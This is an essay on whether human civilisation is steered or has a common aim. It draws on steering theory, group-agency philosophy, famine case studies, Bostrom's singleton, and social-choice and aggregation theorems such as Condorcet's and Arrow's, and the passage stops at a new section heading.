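# Is Anyone Steering Human Civilisation? Control, Common Aims and the Risks of Division

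## What does it mean to ask whether anyone is steering civilisation?

Human civilisation today consists of more than eight billion people and the states, firms, markets and machines through which they deal with one another. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have long asked whether anyone directs this system as a whole, whether it has an aim, and how dangerous it would be if it had none. David Christian, a historian in Sydney, stated the problem briefly and plainly in 2015, when the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Christian's subject is "big history", which runs from the origin of the universe to the present. His reply, *Is Anyone In Charge Of This Thing?*, describes humanity itself as the most powerful thinking machine we know of, made up of billions of brains in contact across space and time and lately sped up by millions of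 networked computers.

Christian reaches this view through a history of networks. Neurons are cells that make simple choices, and a brain full of them can make subtle ones. Human language then connected brains across regions and generations, which Christian calls collective learning. A passage of his book *Maps of Time* (2004), available in New Learning Online's *Christian Explains the Uniqueness of the Learning Species*, explains that language is precise enough for what one person finds out to enter a common pool. The pool outlives the person, so each newcomer starts from what many earlier generations knew. OER Project's *What Is Collective Learning?*, a text for schools, contrasts humans with chimpanzees, which crack nuts with stones but cannot improve the stones and pass the improvement on. *The Noösphere* (Christian, 2017) compares the change to farming, in that other animals forage for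 information individually while humans domesticated it. Shared knowledge opened up new flows of energy, and on his dating, the human "sphere of mind" had become the main driver of change on the earth's surface by the middle of the twentieth century.

None of this requires a director. In *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*, another answer to the Edge question, the science writer Matt Ridley (2015) used the old example of the pencil, which takes thousands of people to make, though none of them knows how to make one. A network can have an ability that no one in it has. This is why Christian's essay ends uneasily, asking whether anyone is in charge of the machine, whom it serves and what it wants. He worries most about "whether there is any coherence to its thinking", or whether its parts will pull in different directions until it breaks down, with catastrophic consequences for later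 generations.

Christian offers no evidence that a breakdown is coming, and in so short an essay he does not try to. He suggests that if no one is in charge, perhaps nothing steers civilisation; that if nothing steers it, perhaps it lacks coherence; and that without coherence it may break down. Each of these steps could be wrong, because they link separate questions that can have different answers.

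- Is anyone in control? This is about who decides, and whether the decisions take effect.
- Does the whole have an aim? A kingdom under an erratic king has a controller and no steady aim. A crowd of pilgrims walking to the same shrine has an aim and no leader.
- What follows if it has none? Nobody controls the English language and it has no goal, yet few people expect it to collapse. A power grid without common control would be another matter.

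### Steering

People use the word "steering" for almost anything that keeps a system on course, so it needs a definition. The German sociologist Renate Mayntz gives it four elements in *Steering*, a handbook chapter on the theory of political planning that developed in West Germany from the 1960s. They are a steering subject, typically a government or other public authority; instruments, in particular law; a goal; and a target, meaning the group or process that the subject wants to move. Steering is therefore someone's deliberate attempt to move a social system towards a goal. Mayntz (2004), in *Governance Theory als fortentwickelte Steuerungstheorie?*, insists on separating the act from its effect, so a government whose reform fails has still steered.

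Separating the elements of steering makes it easier to identify what went wrong. When the ambitious reforms of the post-war decades disappointed, political scientists found faults in every element. Planners had too little information or a mistaken theory of causes. They chose an unsuitable instrument, or lacked the money or legal authority to use a better one. Officials carried out good designs badly. The people a policy targeted resisted it, or complied only with the parts they liked. Mayntz therefore distinguishes the subject's capacity to steer from the target's steerability. Either can be missing when the other is present, as when a competent government faces an unresponsive economy or a responsive population lacks competent leaders.

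Steering is also narrower than governance, which in its wide sense covers every way people coordinate, including markets and voluntary self-regulation. Civilisation plainly has governance in that sense, but whether it is steered is more doubtful. Mayntz wrote in 2004 that it makes no sense to speak of central political steering at the global level. Her later chapter ends by calling steering, in the sense of forcefully guiding specific processes to a defined end, an illusion in a world as complex as today's. She grants in the same chapter that steering "continues to be part of political reality", so she is probably rejecting only the ambitious kind. She also observes that where the people under a rule help to write and enforce it, those who steer are no longer easy to tell apart from those being steered. For civilisation as a whole, the two could never be fully distinct, since anyone who steered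 it would also be part of it.

### Feeding a city

A city's food supply shows how much order can arise without anyone steering. In *There Are No Absolute Principles*, Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French campaigner for free trade, recalled visiting Paris, where a million people would die within days if supplies stopped. Yet they slept peacefully, he wrote, because people in eighty French departments had worked that day, without any joint plan, to send in roughly what the city needed. Bastiat credited self-interest and free exchange, and thought a minister who took over the job would almost certainly multiply the city's suffering. He used this observation to argue against tariffs and did not test his explanation.

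The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) provides better evidence, and for a whole country. The office, which audits British public spending for Parliament, found that businesses had kept food available overall through the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a run of cyber-attacks, in most cases without significant government intervention. The firms had a commercial reason to do so and could switch suppliers fast. In Mayntz's terms, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs is a would-be steering subject, and since 2025 it has had a goal, a supply chain better prepared for disruption. But it mostly lacks instruments. The sector is largely unregulated outside food safety and standards, and the department has few ways to make firms more resilient. It has also yet to set out how it will reach its goal or measure progress.

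This system has drawbacks. Food price inflation peaked at 19.2% in March 2023, and during the pandemic the department spent £200 million on food boxes for clinically vulnerable people. The system has not yet faced a disruption severe enough to break it. The National Audit Office warns that the pursuit of efficiency has made the supply chain more vulnerable, and that such a disruption would require much greater government intervention.

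China in the late 1950s had the reverse arrangement. The central government controlled the production, distribution and consumption of food, had banned private markets, and took grain from the countryside to feed urban workers, to export and to fill reserves. There was a subject, with instruments, a goal and a target. Between 1959 and 1961, 16.5 to 45 million people died of famine, most of them in rural areas. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that even after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole held almost three times the food needed to prevent high famine mortality. They also found that death rates were higher in the provinces that produced more food per head.

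Meng and colleagues' explanation is that the government set each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not easily adjust when a harvest fell short. As an invented example, suppose two districts have equal populations, and each needs 25 units of grain to survive. Planners expect the richer district to harvest 100 units and the poorer 60, and want to leave each with 50, so they set quotas of 50 and 10. Both harvests then fall by 30%, to 70 and 42, but the quotas stay the same. The richer district keeps 20 units and the poorer keeps 32. The combined 52 units would be enough for everyone, but people in the richer district starve. By a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43% of the famine's deaths to this mechanism. Other policies of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation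 and collective farming, could account for some of the rest.

Markets can also leave people to starve, so it would be too quick to conclude with Bastiat that governments should stay out of the food supply. In the Bengal famine of 1943, according to the economist Amartya Sen, part of the trouble was that rural labourers in the stricken areas could not buy food from regions with a surplus. The cases support only the more modest conclusion that knowing whether anyone is steering is not enough to predict whether people will eat.

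### Coherence and agency

Coherence is the degree to which a system's actions fit one consistent set of aims and do not undo each other. A government that pays some farmers to drain wetlands and others to restore them is, to that extent, incoherent. A coherent system is not necessarily good, since it can consistently pursue a terrible aim.

Coherence is also hard to measure. In a small survey, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) defined it in three ways: how well an entity's behaviour can be explained as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function (one unchanging numerical scale of preferences), how well the behaviour matches a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Six raters with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning ranked 60 organisations, people, animals and AI models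 by coherence, and five others ranked the same list by intelligence. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the more intelligent entities were judged less coherent. But the raters of coherence disagreed widely, while the raters of intelligence largely agreed, and Sohl-Dickstein treats the result as a pilot. He also concedes that a clever entity may look incoherent because observers cannot follow its plans. In a 2026 follow-up, researchers at Anthropic measured coherence instead of surveying opinions, but they studied AI systems, not societies. Given how much the survey's raters disagreed about the coherence of individual entities, confident statements about the coherence of the world deserve some suspicion.

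Sohl-Dickstein suggests in the survey that living creatures may owe their coherence to evolution, which lets extra intelligence persist only where it helps them survive and reproduce. Christian similarly says that natural selection keeps organisms' choices mostly in line with survival. But there is only one global civilisation, so selection could not have picked it from a population of rivals for being well ordered. It may therefore lack the coherence that evolution gives organisms. Neither author draws this inference, and it is far from a proof, since people can also create order on purpose. Still, it seems a better reason for Christian's worry than the mere thought that nobody is in charge.

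Some groups, called group agents, are organised so that they form their own judgements and goals and act on them. The philosopher Christian List (2021) counts corporations, courts and states among them. In *Five elements of group agency*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) gives examples that show what this organisation adds. A sunflower follows the sun, but it is not an agent, because it cannot pursue its end by different means as circumstances change. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together for a shared goal, but they are not a group agent, because nothing about them as a group settles what they would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, and the procedures survive changes of staff. Whether humanity has anything similar is a further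 question, but the beach example shows that many people wanting the same thing would not be enough to make humanity a group agent.

### Divided worlds and singletons

Fragmentation means that many independent actors with different aims divide the highest-level decisions among them, as sovereign states do now. A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached by acting together. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) argues that some coordination problems, such as arms races, may have no solution in a world with a large number of independent agencies at the top level. If two rivals each double their arsenals, neither gains on the other and both are poorer, even if no war follows. Fragmentation makes such failures possible but not certain, and independent decision-makers sometimes coordinate rather well, as Britain's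 competing food firms did.

Bostrom calls the opposite of a fragmented world a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be good, bad or neutral, and whether anyone should want one is a separate dispute.

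The concept of a singleton is much broader than that of a world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. A singleton could also contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. It might not even have a government. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as an "agency" in a broad sense.

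Bostrom's most surprising case is a moral code that enforces itself by requiring its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. As more people adopt the code, staying outside becomes a greater disadvantage. If followers can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, the remaining outsiders may join out of self-interest, and the code could become universal. Bostrom says it would then be a singleton if it were also detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

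In such a world, Christian's question about who is in charge would have no ordinary answer, because there would be no ruler or capital. Mayntz's steering subject would be hard to find, yet the whole would have a direction. It is less clear that it would be an agent by Pettit's standard. Unless the code also gave its followers a way to settle unforeseen cases, they would be like the rescuers on the beach, who agreed about the child in the water but had no way to decide, as a group, what to do next.

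## Can humanity as a whole have a goal?

People say that humanity wants peace, or that it is trying to cure cancer. These phrases may only be shorthand for what many individuals want and do. Whether they could be literally true depends on what a group needs to have a goal of its own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who have worked out the most detailed answer, argue in *Group agency* (2011) that some groups are agents over and above their members.

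List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent must meet, human or not. It must have representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be; and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. List's example is a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it. A library is full of representations and a petition expresses a desire, but neither is an agent because neither can act on its surroundings.

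List's reason for thinking that a company literally has beliefs and desires is that economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as agents. When our best theories cannot do without some property, he argues, we have provisional grounds for thinking it real, as we do with gravity. We have no such grounds for the pedestrians on a street, because crediting them with a joint purpose would explain nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and held that something is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. For List, successful prediction is only evidence that the three conditions hold.

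List also allows for deep disagreement and power struggles inside a group agent, so the fact that people agree about very little does not by itself rule out humanity being one. Humanity would need something that turns those disagreements into a position it then acts on.

### Three judges

Voting can fail to do this even in a very small group. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach a contract of that kind.

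| | Valid contract? | Conduct in breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two premises and derive the verdict from the results, the defendant loses, because two judges accept each premise. None of the judges has reasoned badly, but different majorities support the two premises, and only Judge C belongs to both. A court that accepted every majority view would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant is not liable.

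Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group cannot be certain of both following its members' views on every question and keeping its own views consistent. In another of his examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss bearable, and each rejects a different one of these claims. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, although two of the three accept each claim. Groups that never discuss their reasons soon face the same dilemma, because their verdicts on some questions may logically commit them to an answer on a later one.

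List and Pettit proved that the problem affects many procedures besides majority voting, and related theorems apply to combining preferences. Pettit proposes that members check each vote against earlier ones and, if they clash, discuss which to give up. The group may then adopt a view on some point that most of its members reject, which is why he says that it has a mind of its own. So even a perfect opinion poll of everyone alive might not reveal what humanity believes. If the combined answers conflicted, someone would have to resolve the conflict, and everyone else would have to go along with the result.

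Treating a group as having "a mind of its own" can, however, hide which of its members is steering it. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge A foresees that the defendant will lose. A insincerely votes that there was no contract, which changes the majority on that question, and the defendant goes free. The court's official belief is now that no contract existed, although two of its three judges think one did. Explaining the ruling by the court's beliefs alone would miss A's tactics. The court may still be an agent, since its finding can bind it in later cases.

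### From a company to humanity

A company meets List's conditions fairly easily. It has accounts and forecasts, it sets targets, and its staff act on them. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. He also discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have closed that gap.

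States also qualify, though less neatly. A state has statistical offices and intelligence services to inform it, laws and budgets that express its aims, and officials to carry them out. Its ministries may work against each other, but a cabinet or a court can usually settle serious disputes. In a civil war, rival bodies claim the right to settle them, and the state may stop being a single agent.

The United Nations is a borderline case. Its Charter sets out purposes, its agencies collect information, and its Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the organisation was a legal person that could bring claims of its own. When it runs a refugee programme, it can form a plan and revise it as conditions change. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a substantive decision, most General Assembly resolutions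 are only recommendations, and governments lend the organisation its peacekeepers. It is therefore an agent on some questions but may have no position on others, especially where the great powers disagree. Even a much stronger United Nations would not automatically be humanity acting as one, because its members are states and most people take no part in its decisions.

Humanity has something corresponding to each of List's conditions. The common pool of knowledge that David Christian describes is far larger than any company's, almost everyone would like to avoid a nuclear war, and humans together have enormous effects on the world. But the pool of knowledge is full of contradictions, and no procedure determines which of its contents count as humanity's own beliefs. A wish that billions of people share still belongs to those people as individuals, like the wish of the strangers on Pettit's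 beach to save the child. Above all, nothing turns the knowledge and the wishes into a plan for what humanity as a whole does, and revises that plan when it fails.

Pettit adds that a human group agent needs a voice that its members authorise to speak for it. This can be one person's voice or one that the members construct through procedures. They must knowingly go along with it, though they may do so unwillingly, like a worker who takes a job only to avoid starving. No voice has this standing for humanity, and people cannot go along with a plan they have never heard of.

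### The global brain

Some writers think that humanity is already a kind of organism, and that it is a mistake to look for someone who speaks for it. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, argued in *The Global Superorganism* (2007) that global society is a living system in which the market provides distributed control. He wrote that computer networks are becoming its nervous system and, together with their users, will form a "global brain" that can learn and make decisions. On this view, humanity could have goals that individuals are unaware of, just as no neuron is aware of what a person is thinking.

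Pettit's account of insects gives this view some support. An ant colony survives changes in its food supply, nest sites and enemies without any ant needing to intend this. Pettit assumes that human beings do not form agents in the same way, because we treat what people do for a group as actions they can answer for, not as reflexes. That does not clearly rule out Heylighen's view, since people who buy and sell act deliberately and can answer for each trade, yet their trades may together produce something none of them foresaw.

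Evidence could help to decide whether humanity has a goal, but it would have to show more than a trend. World energy use has risen for two centuries, but a trend can last as long as the same forces keep pushing, just as rivers keep flowing to the sea. A system with a goal keeps reaching the same result by other means when something blocks the usual route. List and Pettit's standard example is a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It detects how each bottle is lying and adjusts its movements, so it can handle bottles of different sizes in different positions. Bad lighting can mislead it, and such mistakes are good evidence that a representation is guiding its behaviour. An investigator would also have to name the goal in advance, because it is too easy to look back at any history and describe its outcome as the goal.

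Food markets seem to adapt to purchasing power, and the separate aims of buyers and sellers explain that well enough without a shared goal. When British firms switched suppliers to keep food available, it looked like the flexible pursuit of a goal. But if the goal were to feed people, the system should also have fed hungry people who had no money, and it did not do so in Bengal in 1943.

The behaviour of individual ants also explains what a colony does, yet the colony still seems to have goals. But natural selection has acted on whole colonies, which explains why the ants' separate reactions serve the colony in so many different circumstances. Global civilisation has no such history of selection. The geologist Peter Haff's claim that every system has the purpose of surviving does not help, because it would not single humanity out. Heylighen's view would be much more convincing if someone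 found the world system repeatedly correcting its course towards an end that no government, firm or movement was pursuing. Showing this would need careful measurement, since the raters in Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's survey could not agree even on the coherence of single organisations and animals.

### Judging humanity as if it were an agent

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, says in an essay in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cooperation* (2020) that humanity "is not a coherent agent", so thinking from its perspective can feel unnatural. He recommends doing so anyway. That perspective includes the hundred billion people who have already lived, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote, and all the generations still to come.

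Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining great power while still immature. He suggests that, besides asking how individuals treat one another, we can ask whether the dispositions of humanity as a whole improve or damage its chances of flourishing. We could then call a civilisation imprudent, as we might a person.

Comparing humanity to a person can reveal failures that are easy to miss when looking at people one at a time. People might treat their contemporaries decently and still do almost nothing about a danger two hundred years away. But the comparison is less helpful for understanding what causes such failures and how to remedy them. A reckless teenager may listen to good advice, whereas humanity can take reckless risks even when every government is being careful by its own standards, as in an arms race. Advice to be more prudent might only lead the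 rivals to buy more weapons. They would need a way to limit their arsenals together and to check that each side had complied.

### Duties without an agent

If humanity is not an agent, it is not obvious that it can have duties, although people often say that it must end extreme poverty or stop climate change. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), Bill Wringe defends the possibility that it can. The idea is attractive partly because it could explain who has the duty to fulfil certain rights. If everyone has a right to enough food, someone must have the duty to see that they get it, and when no person or institution clearly has that duty, it could fall to humanity. Wringe accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that humanity is not an agent. He tries to undermine the principle that only agents can have moral obligations by answering two arguments for it.

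One argument is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible ("ought" implies "can") and only agents can do things, so a group that is not an agent can have no duties. Wringe (2018), in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, answers that people can do things together without forming an agent. He imagines a boat that starts to sink close to land. If the passengers who can swim jump out, the crew can bring the others ashore. No single swimmer can save the boat by jumping, and there is no time to set up a way of deciding together. Yet if the swimmers stay and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly plead that saving the others was impossible.

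The philosopher Felix Pinkert has proposed a stricter account of joint ability, which also requires the people involved to believe that their own contributions are necessary. Wringe thinks that obligations cannot depend on such beliefs, because a person could then reduce a group's obligations just by making its members pessimistic.

The other argument is that an obligation must have an addressee, someone who can take it into account in deciding what to do. Wringe agrees, but denies that the addressee must also bear the obligation. He suggests that when young children at a theatre ought not to make a lot of noise, the obligation falls on the children, but its addressees are their parents, who have to make sure the children are not too noisy. Similarly, humanity might bear a duty to end poverty whose addressees are individual people. None of them would have a duty to end poverty alone, but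 they would have duties to act in ways suitably related to ending it, such as helping to set up institutions that could.

Stephanie Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, accepts that groups like humanity have abilities but denies that they have obligations. On her definition, an unorganised group can produce an outcome if and only if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour across the group that would robustly secure the outcome. Humanity can therefore make the earth uninhabitable, and it can probably alleviate global warming. Fifty philosophers at a conference cannot all hit the bull's-eye tonight, because even if they all threw at it, someone would almost certainly miss. Collins recognises that the definition is generous. It implies that humanity can bring it about that everyone who is able to touch their nose does so at four o'clock next Tuesday. An ability of this kind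 is much less than an ability to steer, because it concerns what would happen if people did their parts and does not imply that anyone could get them to do so.

Collins argues that unorganised groups cannot bear obligations because they cannot make decisions, and only something able to make decisions can bear an obligation. In support of the first premise, she says that even if every human being decided to halt climate change, each person would have controlled only his or her own decision. She thinks the same is true if people persuade one another, or promise to act if others will. Björnsson disputes her position in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*. By Collins's account, he finds it incredible that people on a beach could be able to rescue a swimmer and yet be unable to decide to. She replies that being able to produce an outcome does not imply being able to decide on it,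 since the weather produces outcomes too. A decision shapes the later intentions and actions of whoever made it, and the crowd on the beach has no intentions of its own for a decision to shape. This seems right, at least for groups as loose as humanity.

The second premise is easier to doubt. Collins defends it by pointing out that obligations exist to guide action, and that we make demands of adults and companies but not of infants or volcanoes. She imagines God or aliens using a giant loudspeaker to order humanity to halt climate change. She says each listener would feel that the order overestimated what he or she could do. But Wringe can reply that the order might still guide the listeners by giving them a reason to build something that could carry it out. The obligation would then affect what happened even though humanity had not decided anything.

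That reply shows that a collective duty could be useful to individuals, but not quite that the collective bears it. In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins answers a similar proposal from Olle Blomberg by saying that she could deliberate about what her dog ought to do, even from the dog's point of view, without this giving the dog a duty. The point also counts against Wringe's theatre example. It is at least as natural to say that the parents have a duty to restrain their children, and that very young children have no duty at all.

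The sinking boat is harder to explain away. Collins can say that each swimmer had a duty to jump because the lives at stake were valuable and the swimmers could save them together. But suppose that the boat will stay afloat only if ten swimmers leave, and that each of them knows the other nine will not move. Jumping alone would then save nobody, so it is hard to see why any of them has a duty to jump, yet ten people who could have saved the others let them drown. Collins holds that individuals in such cases should do what they can, at reasonable cost, to show that they will play their part if the others will. She concedes that if the others are completely unwilling to cooperate and showing willingness has any cost at all, her account may yield no verdict. Wringe could still say that the ten had failed in a duty they held together. This is an advantage of his view, and it would matter most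 for problems such as climate change, where many people expect others to do too little.

This advantage is limited, because Wringe admits that he has not explained which individuals acquire which duties. In his 2018 paper he tries only to remove an objection to global obligations, not to show that any exist. Even if they do exist, it would not follow that humanity has a goal. On his view, the swimmers can have an obligation to save the other passengers even if every swimmer is determined to stay in the boat.

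## If every part has a clear goal, does the whole have one?

No existing procedure turns humanity's knowledge and wishes into a plan, but perhaps someone could design one. Most people, firms and governments know roughly what they want, and a voting system or market that combined those wants properly might produce a goal for the whole. Mathematicians and economists have looked for such a method since the eighteenth century, and much of what they have found is discouraging. For example, a group can lack a consistent aim even when each member has one and nobody lies or makes a mistake.

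### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the oldest example in 1785. Suppose three countries share a fund that can pay for only one project, and they rank the options like this.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | Sea walls | Vaccines | Telescope |
| Country 2 | Vaccines | Telescope | Sea walls |
| Country 3 | Telescope | Sea walls | Vaccines |

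Countries 1 and 3 prefer sea walls to vaccines, so sea walls win that vote by two to one. Vaccines beat the telescope by the same margin, with the votes of countries 1 and 2. But the telescope beats sea walls, because countries 2 and 3 prefer it. The majority's preferences therefore go round in a circle. Whichever project the fund pays for, two of the three countries would have preferred the same alternative. The group's preferences are inconsistent, as the court's beliefs were in the discursive dilemma.

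Real votes have to end, and here the result depends on the order of voting. If the countries first compare sea walls with vaccines and then put the winner against the telescope, they buy the telescope. If they start with vaccines against the telescope, they end up with sea walls, and if they start with the telescope against sea walls, they get vaccines. A chair who knew the rankings could therefore get any of the three by choosing the order, if everyone voted sincerely. An outsider who saw the telescope being built might reasonably take it for the countries' common aim, even though a different order would have produced something else.

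### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps this is only a fault of majority voting, and a cleverer method would avoid it. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, proved that any method that always avoids it must have some other fault. He considered all the possible ways of turning individual rankings into a group ranking, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

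- The method works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always matches.
- When the method ranks two options, the only preferences it takes into account are those between these two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

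If there are more than two options, no method satisfies all five.

The last condition is the least obvious, but the Borda count illustrates it by breaking it. This method gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. In the table above, all three projects tie on three points. Now suppose that countries 1 and 3 move vaccines to the top of their lists and country 2 moves them to the bottom, without changing anything else. Vaccines now score four points, the telescope three and sea walls two. The telescope now ranks above sea walls, although no country has changed its view of which of those two is better.

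Whether this is a defect is debatable. How people rank vaccines may indicate how strongly they feel about the other projects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have written little to justify excluding such information. Dropping the condition is therefore a legitimate way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but the Borda count also rewards insincerity, since voters can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last.

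The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982, from results like Arrow's, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. That seems too strong. Arrow proved that no method works for every possible combination of rankings, but not how often the troublesome combinations occur. In 1948 Duncan Black identified a large class of cases where they do not. Suppose that governments are choosing how deeply to cut emissions, and that each has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. This holds even if the governments disagree bitterly about the right level, as long as they all see the options as lying along the same line.

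Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that discussion sometimes helps people see their options in this way. But global problems usually have several dimensions, and Black's guarantee does not apply to such choices. A climate agreement, for example, must also settle who pays and who receives the technology.

Another way out is to ask how strongly people prefer one option to another and add up the answers. Arrow rejected this because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If he was wrong, a group could rank its options by total utility without cycles. But the group would still need a common scale for comparing a Norwegian's gain with a Nigerian's loss, and people who disagreed about the outcome would probably disagree about the scale too.

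A weaker consistency requirement is that a group which strictly prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, but its ties can be irregular. For example, it may be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. Allan Gibbard showed that the only methods this adds are oligarchies. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never does so if any oligarch prefers the other option. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have a similar power to block, although they need other members' votes to pass anything. An oligarchy avoids contradicting itself partly by having no preference whenever the oligarchs disagree.

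Arrow's "dictator" need not be in charge of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three that includes Zelig, a conformist who always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. Zelig's view therefore always has a majority, so Zelig meets the definition of a dictator despite always following someone else. If world events always went the way one government wanted, we would still have to find out whether that government was leading or following.

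### What does a market want?

People settle far more through buying and selling than through voting, so markets might be a more promising place to look for a common aim. Economists often model all the consumers in a country as one "representative" consumer with stable preferences. If this were justified, we could describe an economy's aims much as we describe a person's, but in the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the usual assumptions about individuals do not justify it.

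Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people would like to have at given prices, minus the amount they already own. It assumes ideal individuals, each with consistent preferences and each choosing the best bundle of goods they can afford. As Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains, only three properties of these individuals' excess demand are certain to carry over to the total:

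- Continuity: a tiny change in prices does not make demand jump.
- Walras' law: the total value of excess demand is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that any pattern of excess demand with these three properties, however strange, could come from an economy of ideal individuals, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero.

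The whole can lose even basic consistency. A sensible shopper who picks bundle x when they could afford y will not pick y on another day when they could afford x. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and a market can violate it. Suppose a baker owns 35 loaves and a weaver owns 35 lengths of cloth. The baker always wants to end up with three loaves for every length of cloth, and the weaver wants three lengths of cloth for every loaf.

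| Prices | Baker wants | Weaver wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf 2, cloth 1 | 30 loaves, 10 cloth | 7 loaves, 21 cloth | 37 loaves, 31 cloth |
| Loaf 1, cloth 2 | 21 loaves, 7 cloth | 10 loaves, 30 cloth | 31 loaves, 37 cloth |

At the first set of prices, the two together ask for 37 loaves and 31 lengths of cloth, which would cost 105, although 31 loaves and 37 lengths would cost only 99. At the second set of prices, they ask for 31 loaves and 37 lengths at a cost of 105, although their first choice would now cost only 99. A single shopper who did this would seem confused, especially since the pair always want more of whichever good is more expensive. But neither the baker nor the weaver is confused. The baker likes bread, and becomes richer when bread becomes more expensive. Price changes shift money between the two, and the richer one's tastes have more effect on the total.

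The example also shows how a market can fail to reach balance. If the two prices were equal, the pair would want exactly the 35 loaves and 35 lengths of cloth that exist. But if a loaf costs twice as much as a length of cloth, they want 37 loaves, two more than there are, and less cloth than there is. If shortages push prices up and surpluses push them down, bread becomes even more expensive relative to cloth, and the market moves further from the prices at which it would balance.

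Kirman argues that economists adopted the representative consumer largely to avoid these difficulties, because a single textbook consumer guarantees one stable balance of supply and demand. He finds no plausible justification for assuming that a group of people behaves like an individual, even if all of them are rational, and thinks the idea deserves "a decent burial".

The theorem shows only what could happen. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, points out that records of total consumption over time rarely violate the consistency expected of a single shopper. This is some evidence that real economies behave better than Debreu's worst cases, but it is fairly weak because most of these economies were growing. If a country could not have afforded this year's purchases last year, comparing the two years cannot reveal an inconsistency.

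### Preferring what nobody prefers

Even when total purchases look exactly like one person's choices, that imaginary person, called the representative consumer, may be a bad guide to what anyone wants. In 1984, Michael Jerison constructed a theoretical economy in which the representative consumer prefers situation A to situation B while every real consumer prefers B to A. Kirman considered this a fatal flaw in using representative consumers to judge policies.

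Jerison later found a much larger conflict in an economy of two people with equal incomes. When the price of one good doubles, each person needs 75% more income to be as well off as before. The representative consumer, whose purchases equal their combined purchases at every price and income, needs only about 12% more. If a government doubled the price and raised both incomes by 40%, both people would be worse off, but an economist who judged welfare only by the representative consumer would report an improvement.

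The conflict arises because the two people need slightly different amounts of compensation as the price rises. An average amount leaves one of them short, and Jerison gave them tastes that make them buy much less of the good as soon as they are short. Their total purchases then fall, so the good seems not to have been very important to them.

These are peculiar tastes, and Jerison did not think that economists should give up representative consumers altogether. In his 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have removed the disagreement. He also proved that the conflict cannot be large for ordinary price changes if people receive fixed shares of total income and buy more of every good as they get richer. In examples based on economists' growth models, he found gaps of less than 3.4%. So the representative consumer may often be accurate enough for practical purposes,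 but economists still have to check its preferences against those of real people, which they cannot do from total figures alone.

### Patience

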